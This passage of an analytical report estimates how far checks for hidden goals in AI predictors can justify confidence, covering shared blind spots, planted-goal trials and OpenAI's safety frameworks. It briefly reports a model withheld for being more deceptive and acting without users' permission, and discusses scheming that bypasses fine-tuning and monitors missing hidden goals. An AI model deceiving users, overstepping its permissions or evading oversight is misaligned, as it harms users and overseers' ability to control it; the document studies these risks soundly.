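Agreement between judges can also be misleading. Kohli (2026, *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, while independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item on average. Their unanimous verdicts were right 90.9% of the time, rather than the 99.99% expected under independence. Some items were hard for people too, but in Kohli's main analysis, shared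 difficulty explained only about 7% of the panel's shortfall in accuracy.

None of these studies measured the correlation between different kinds of check, such as a coherence test and a search of a network's activations. Such checks should be less correlated than two language models' answers to the same question. But a team could lose some of that advantage by using the same model to interpret both sets of results.

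### What a shared blind spot costs

The reviewer in the earlier example thinks there is a 10% chance that a predictor has a goal. If three independent searches, each with 60% sensitivity and a 10% false-alarm rate, all found nothing, that chance would fall to about 1%.

Now suppose that a fifth of possible goals are invisible to all three searches. A network with an invisible goal raises an alarm only as often as a network with no goal, 10% of the time. For the average sensitivity still to be 60%, each search must detect 72.5% of the visible goals. The searches would therefore look exactly the same as before if researchers measured each one separately, but their combined results are weaker:

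| Searches that find nothing | Suspicion if independent | Suspicion if a fifth of goals are invisible |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 2 | 2.1% | 3.0% |
| 3 | 0.97% | 2.4% |
| 5 | 0.19% | 2.2% |
| 10 | 0.003% | 2.2% |

After three searches, nearly all the remaining suspicion is about invisible goals. More searches of the same kind can't reduce the total below

0.02 ÷ (0.02 + 0.9) = 2.2%,

because a null result is just as likely with an invisible goal as with no goal. For any number of such searches to bring the suspicion below 1%, fewer than about 9% of possible goals could be invisible.

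A different kind of search could do much better. Suppose a fourth search finds 60% of the invisible goals but raises an alarm on visible goals only 10% of the time, the same as its false-alarm rate. Its overall sensitivity is just 20%, far below that of the other three. Yet if it finds nothing, the probability that the predictor has a goal falls from 2.4% to 1.2%, whereas another search of the original kind would lower it only to 2.2%, so a team that chose searches by overall sensitivity would choose the wrong one.

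### When unanimous results are suspicious

Agreement can even be a sign that the procedure is faulty. Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, give the example of a police identity parade. A witness picks out a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one about 13% of the time. But the parade has a 1% chance of being biased, perhaps because the suspect looks different from everyone else, in which case each witness picks the suspect 90% of the time, guilty or not.

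Starting from even odds, Gunn and colleagues' formula gives about a 94% probability of guilt after three witnesses all pick the suspect, but only about 59% after ten. Ten correct identifications would be very unlikely in a fair identity parade, so the agreement mostly suggests that the parade was biased. With a 1% chance of bias, no number of unanimous witnesses can establish guilt with 95% confidence. Gunn and colleagues note that ancient Jewish law acquitted a defendant in a capital case if every judge voted to convict.

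This happens because a biased parade makes agreement much more likely than a fair one does. The effect is usually weaker in searches for a goal, because a working search should find nothing most of the time when there is no goal. Suppose there is a 1% chance that all the searches rely on faulty software that never raises an alarm, and that otherwise they are independent, with the same detection and false-alarm rates as before. Three null results would then leave a suspicion of 1.1%, hardly more than without the possible fault.

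The probability that the network has a goal would fall to a minimum of about 0.3% after seven null results, then rise to nearly 7% after 50. It would rise because working searches with a 10% false-alarm rate should raise about five alarms in 50 attempts, even on a network with no goal. If there are no alarms, the software is probably broken, and the results provide little information about the network.

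Teams can guard against this by including networks with known goals among those they search. An alarm on one of these would show that the software can raise alarms. The software could still miss other kinds of goal, so teams should vary the known goals.

### Running every check on the same networks

To find out which checks share blind spots, researchers should run all of them on the same set of networks with planted goals and publish which checks missed each goal. Separate detection rates aren't enough, as the example with invisible goals shows.

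Suppose researchers run the three searches from that example on 100 networks with goals. Each search would miss about 40. All three would miss the same network in about 6 cases if the searches were independent, but in about 16 if a fifth of the goals were invisible. A trial with 100 networks would probably reveal this difference. With 20 networks, the expected numbers would be about 1 and 3, which would be hard to tell apart.

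AuditBench comes closest to such a trial, because Sheshadri and colleagues tried 13 combinations of tools on the same 56 models. But all of them used the same AI investigator, and the trial didn't include coherence tests or comparisons with exact posteriors. The models were also ordinary language models with behaviours added by further training, rather than predictors trained from random weights.

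Researchers would also have to confirm that each planted goal affects the network. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes a preregistered test of 13 AuditBench models. To pass, a model had to show its planted behaviour in more than half of its responses to prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than an unmodified model. Only 7 passed. If the other 6 had been in a joint trial, researchers might have blamed every check for missing behaviour that the models did not reliably show.

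The trial should also include networks without goals, since checks can share false alarms. Three checks that each have a 10% false-alarm rate will all clear about 73% of goal-free networks if their false alarms are independent, but 90% if the false alarms always coincide. Researchers need the joint results for networks with goals and for networks without them to calculate how much a clean result from all three checks should change anyone's confidence.

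People who did not design the checks should choose the planted goals. If the same team did both, its definition of a goal would determine both what it planted and what it looked for, so the trial could miss the blind spot it was meant to find.

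## How much confidence the combined argument can reach

Even if researchers ran every check on the same networks, they would still have some doubt about whether a predictor has a goal. In the earlier example, three searches with a shared blind spot left a 2.4% chance that it does. Suppose the safety case also includes an estimate that a predictor without a goal has a 1 in 10,000 risk of causing serious harm. A manager who looked only at that estimate would badly underestimate the risk, because it leaves out the chance that the predictor has a goal, which is 240 times as large.

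### The conservative bound

Bishop and colleagues worked out how high the overall risk could be. They imagine an expert who will say only two things: that a system's probability of failure is at most y, and that there is a probability x that this claim is false. To be safe, they assume the worst in both cases. If the claim is true, the probability of failure is exactly y, and if it is false, the system always fails. The average is

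P(failure) ≤ (1 − x) × y + x × 1 = x + y − xy.

With a doubt of 2.4% and a permitted risk of 1 in 10,000, the bound is 2.41%. Eliminating the permitted risk would lower it only to 2.4%, while halving the doubt would lower it to 1.21%.

Bishop and colleagues applied the bound to a practice they had seen in real safety cases. Engineers would gather evidence that a system fails less than once in 10,000 demands, then treat the weaker claim that it fails less than once in 1,000 as certain. The bound justifies this only if the engineers are at least 99.91% confident in the stronger claim.

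Successful operation can lower the bound quickly. An expert who is 99% confident that a system fails on at most 1 in 2,000 demands starts with a bound of about 1.05%. After 50 demands without a failure, the bound falls to about 0.057%, since a system that always failed would have failed the first one. But this assumes the tests resemble real use, which is hard to ensure when a system may pursue a goal only in some situations.

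The bound is too pessimistic for many uses, because a predictor with a goal would not always cause serious harm. If a company could keep the chance of serious harm from such a predictor to 1 in 20, perhaps by limiting what the agent behind the guardrail can do, the overall risk would be about 0.13% instead of 2.4%. The company would need separate evidence for the 1 in 20, since the no-goal argument doesn't address how likely harm is if the predictor does have a goal.

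### Mistakes in the argument itself

The calculation behind the 2.4% doubt could also be wrong. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) points out that when a report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion, that is the probability if the report's argument is sound. The overall probability also has to include the risk if the argument is flawed, weighted by the chance of a flaw.

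Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is flawed. The overall probability of catastrophe is then just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure.

This matters for LawZero's training argument, whose geometric version gave a bound of 10^−314 in one example. If that argument has even a one in a million chance of containing a serious mistake, nearly all the risk comes from that chance. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) makes the same criticism of safety estimates for physics experiments, and mentions a talk in which the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10^−40.

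Serious mistakes are not that rare. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if all papers received as much scrutiny as those in top journals. They also discuss a safety analysis of about 30 steps for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, which put the risk of one kind of disaster below 2 in a billion per year. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%.

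The analysis was flawed because it relied partly on the Earth's survival, and people could only find themselves on a planet that had survived. The collider ran for five years before Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed the problem. Their corrected estimate of the risk was even lower, so a flawed argument can still have a true conclusion.

Ord and colleagues divide mistakes into those of theory, model and calculation. For a predictor, a theory mistake might be to treat the exact posterior as a safe standard when it is not. A model mistake might be to assume that networks' errors point in all directions equally often. A calculation mistake could be a bug in the code that scores the tests. Checking the proof by computer would help only with calculation mistakes. In 1954, American physicists understood the theory behind a nuclear bomb but left an important contribution from lithium-7 out of their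 model. The bomb's yield was 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8.

If a tiny risk estimate is mistaken, the true risk is probably higher, because almost every other possible value is higher. Ord and colleagues argue that more evidence can help even though every argument could be flawed, because two independent arguments are less likely to both be flawed than one is. They accept that their own reasoning could be wrong too. Even if there were a 90% chance of that, the estimate in their example would be about 1 in 10 million, still 100 times the report's figure.

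### Working backwards from a target

Suppose a reviewer starts with a 10% suspicion that a predictor has a goal and wants to reduce it to 0.1%. The odds of no goal have to rise from 9:1 to 999:1, so the evidence needs a combined Bayes factor of 999/9, or 111. Six independent searches that all find nothing would be enough if each had a 60% sensitivity and a 10% false-alarm rate, as in the earlier examples, because their combined factor is about 130.

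If some goals escape every check, the combined factor can't exceed one divided by the share of goals that escape. To reach 111, fewer than about 0.9% of possible goals can escape, even if the checks catch all the others. The starting suspicion makes a big difference to what researchers would have to show:

| Starting suspicion | Bayes factor needed to reach 0.1% | Largest share of goals that can escape | Planted goals to catch without a miss |
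|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 999 | 0.1% | about 3,000 |
| 20% | 250 | 0.4% | about 750 |
| 10% | 111 | 0.9% | about 330 |
| 1% | 10 | 9.9% | 29 |

The last column shows how many networks with planted goals the checks would have to catch, without missing any, for researchers to be 95% confident that the share of goals that escape the checks is small enough. The planted goals would have to be a fair sample of the goals that training might produce, and nobody knows how to draw such a sample.

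Two reviewers can therefore agree on every test result and still disagree about whether to use the predictor. They will probably disagree mostly about the training argument, which is the main reason to start with a low suspicion that the predictor has a goal. Suppose a reviewer is 90% confident that this argument is sound, and thinks there is a 30% chance of a goal if it is not. Her starting suspicion is then at least 3% (10% × 30%), however small the theorem's bound is. To start at 1%, she would have to be about 97% confident in the argument, which seems hard to justify when nobody has measured R_shell or C_bad.

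### A panel of simulated experts

In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) tried to calculate confidence in an AI safety case. They applied Assurance 2.0 to a template for arguing that a model poses no unacceptable risk of helping with cyberattacks. Some of the probabilities they needed were about people's future behaviour, such as whether managers would take a model offline in an emergency.

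They used the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates, see a summary of everyone's answers and then revise their own. They had no access to human experts, so they used 50 copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and gave each a role, such as economist or policy analyst. The panel answered for up to five rounds and stopped early if the standard deviation of its estimates fell below 10 percentage points. The final average gave more weight to the simulated experts whose answers changed least between rounds.

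The panel's first test used 100 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, all posted after the model's training data ended. On these questions, the panel's probabilities were less extreme than the human forecasters' and better calibrated. This is only modest evidence that its estimates are useful, because a forecaster can be well calibrated by giving every question the same probability, as long as that probability matches the share of questions that resolve "yes".

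The panel then estimated the probability that each of eight defeaters in the cyberattack case was true. It gave seven between 62% and 73%, including the worry that developers have an incentive not to shut a model down. It gave the eighth, that models scheme and bypass fine-tuning, 19%. When Barrett and colleagues repeated the process ten times, the estimates varied by only a few points. This consistency, which they see as an advantage, doesn't show that the estimates are accurate, because 50 copies of one model probably share many of the same errors.

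Combining the probabilities was harder. Barrett and colleagues took one small part of the case, the argument described earlier for taking an AI system offline within a week of a new kind of cyberattack. That argument needs seven judgements to all be right. To reach 95% confidence overall, they would have needed about 99.3% confidence in each judgement, whether they multiplied the confidences or added up the chances of each judgement being wrong.

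Bloomfield and Rushby, who proposed both methods, no longer recommend them for general use. But if all seven judgements have to be right, no method can give 95% confidence overall unless confidence in each judgement is at least 95%.

Barrett and colleagues also had trouble with harms that nobody has thought of. The template relies on monitoring to catch new kinds of cyberattack, but assessing the risk that monitoring will miss them requires some idea of what they would look like. A team searching a predictor for unfamiliar goals has the same problem.

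The exercise did produce some useful tools, including a checklist of likely defeaters, among them biases such as overconfidence, and a score for deciding which defeater to investigate first. The score adds the probability that the defeater is true to the confidence gained by refuting it, then divides the sum by the effort required. In Barrett and colleagues' example, evidence that attacks can go undetected for weeks scored 1.38, compared with 0.85 for evidence that managers ignore shutdown procedures. They conclude that the numbers are better for comparisons like this than for deciding how much to trust the whole case.

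They also suggest making a weaker claim that the evidence can support with more confidence. Suppose raising the permitted risk from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 lets a team reduce its doubt from 2.4% to 1%. The weaker claim would lower the conservative bound from 2.4% to 1.1%.

### What OpenAI says about its models

Developers already have to decide how far to trust systems that plan and act. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* states that the company will not deploy a model with "High" capabilities until the associated risks are "sufficiently minimized". An internal group of leaders recommends safeguards, and senior management approves or rejects them. They have to judge how small a risk must be to count as "sufficiently minimized".

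OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes the evidence and safeguards the company now combines. OpenAI evaluates how models behave, monitors their reasoning and actions, and trains them in sandboxes, which are isolated computing environments, without live internet access. It also has teams of its strongest models try to break out. The company relies heavily on containment during this stage because it "cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm". Containment reduces the chance that a bad aim would lead to harm, but not the doubt about what a model is trying to do.

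In September, OpenAI also published guidelines for safer training by reinforcement learning, in which models learn from rewards. The Indian Express, in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, quotes the company as calling safety cases "an aspirational north star". OpenAI acknowledged that it is hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. The guidelines, which do not cover deployment, suggest tracking whether models recognise tests and setting thresholds that would block further progress. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thought following the guidelines fully would be a great improvement but was not sure it would be enough.

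None of these statements gives a probability that a model has harmful aims. OpenAI still cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, according to thezvi, after tests found that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes went ahead without users' permission. A company can hold back a model that clearly fails without calculating a probability, but when a model passes, the company needs some idea of how much doubt remains.

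OpenAI has since proposed that developers show they have sufficient safeguards before their models pass each of several successive capability limits. The first limit would focus on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour, according to *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (A News, 2026). The company suggests setting limits partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text.

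A rule like this could also affect predictors, since a system can predict very well without acting on anything. A system that returns only a probability would give people little to monitor. Outsiders may also have more doubt than the developer. InfoCom reports in *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) that nobody outside OpenAI can verify the company's published perplexity figures, because they come from its internal code.

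### What different uses require

Other industries require more confidence where the risks are greater. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of aircraft software, which has five assurance levels. Barrett and colleagues note that no comparable standard exists for frontier AI, so developers have to decide for themselves how much evidence is enough.

For a predictor, the risk from a hidden goal is roughly the doubt multiplied by the chance that a goal would cause serious harm in that use. The largest acceptable doubt is therefore the acceptable risk divided by that chance. These figures are only an illustration:

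| Use | Chance that a goal would cause serious harm | Acceptable risk | Largest acceptable doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research, with experts reviewing every answer | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 10% |
| One of several safeguards on an agent with few permissions | 1 in 20 | 1 in 1,000 | 2% |
| Main safeguard on an agent that controls important systems | 1 in 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.02% |
| Sole basis for a decision that could kill millions of people | Certain | 1 in a million | 0.0001% |

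A doubt of 2.4% would be low enough only for the first use. Six independent searches could reduce a reviewer's 10% suspicion to about 0.09%, which would be low enough for the second. For the third, the same reviewer would need a Bayes factor of about 555, which requires that fewer than 0.2% of goals escape every check.

The last use would need a Bayes factor of about 111,000. Even if a team calculated such a figure, the chance of a mistake in its argument would almost certainly be far greater than one in a million, so the no-goal claim alone is not enough to support a decision like that.

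A company can sometimes reduce how much depends on the predictor instead of gathering more evidence. Engineers did this at the Sizewell B nuclear plant. The original requirement was that the main protection system should fail at most once in 10,000 demands, but experts couldn't agree that the evidence supported this. Bishop and colleagues describe how a review of the whole plant then found that a limit of once in 1,000 would be enough, partly because the simpler backup system could provide more of the protection. Later testing supported the revised figure with high confidence.

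A company using a predictor as a guardrail could add a second guardrail of a different design, or require a person to approve any action that cannot be undone. But it would lose the benefit if it trusted the guardrail enough to give the agent more permissions.

The decision also depends on what would happen without the predictor. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) points out that doing nothing is also a choice, so people often have to work with rough probabilities from experts. If a company is going to run an agent anyway, an imperfect predictor may be much better than no guardrail. The case for using the predictor is weaker if the company would otherwise leave the agent switched off.

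### Which judgements are about values

The doubt and the chance of harm are questions of fact, even though nobody knows the answers precisely. The acceptable risk is a value judgement that depends on how people weigh possible deaths against benefits such as new medicines, and on whether those who bear the risk have agreed to it. A guardrail that is too strict blocks useful actions, so people also have to decide how many of these they would give up to prevent one harmful action.

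Ord and colleagues show how to put a number on such a judgement. In 2008, critics worried that the Large Hadron Collider might destroy the Earth. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths, then with about 6.5 billion people alive, the probability of disaster had to be below about 1.5 in 10 million. Even if there was only a 1 in 10,000 chance that the safety argument was flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw had to be below 0.15%. The limit would be much lower for someone who also counted the loss of all future generations.

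The choice between the conservative bound and a best estimate is also partly a value judgement. Someone who thinks a catastrophe would be much worse than a missed benefit has more reason to plan for the worst case. Evidence about networks can help determine how far apart the two numbers are, but not how cautious to be.

OpenAI accepts that developers should not make all of these choices. InfoCom reports that OpenAI thinks society must decide how far AI should be allowed to exceed human intelligence. Business Today, in *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks*, quotes the company saying that any move to AI that improves itself without human involvement must depend on "informed democratic choices". OpenAI also wants international standards to define what counts as high-quality evidence.

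Such standards could also set how much confidence each use requires. Bishop and colleagues note that during the licensing of Sizewell B, it was unclear how confident the regulator needed to be. A British study group later discussed a rule that engineers should be "as confident as reasonably practicable", to complement the existing rule that risks should be as low as reasonably practicable. Nobody had adopted the proposed rule when Bishop and colleagues wrote about it in 2011.
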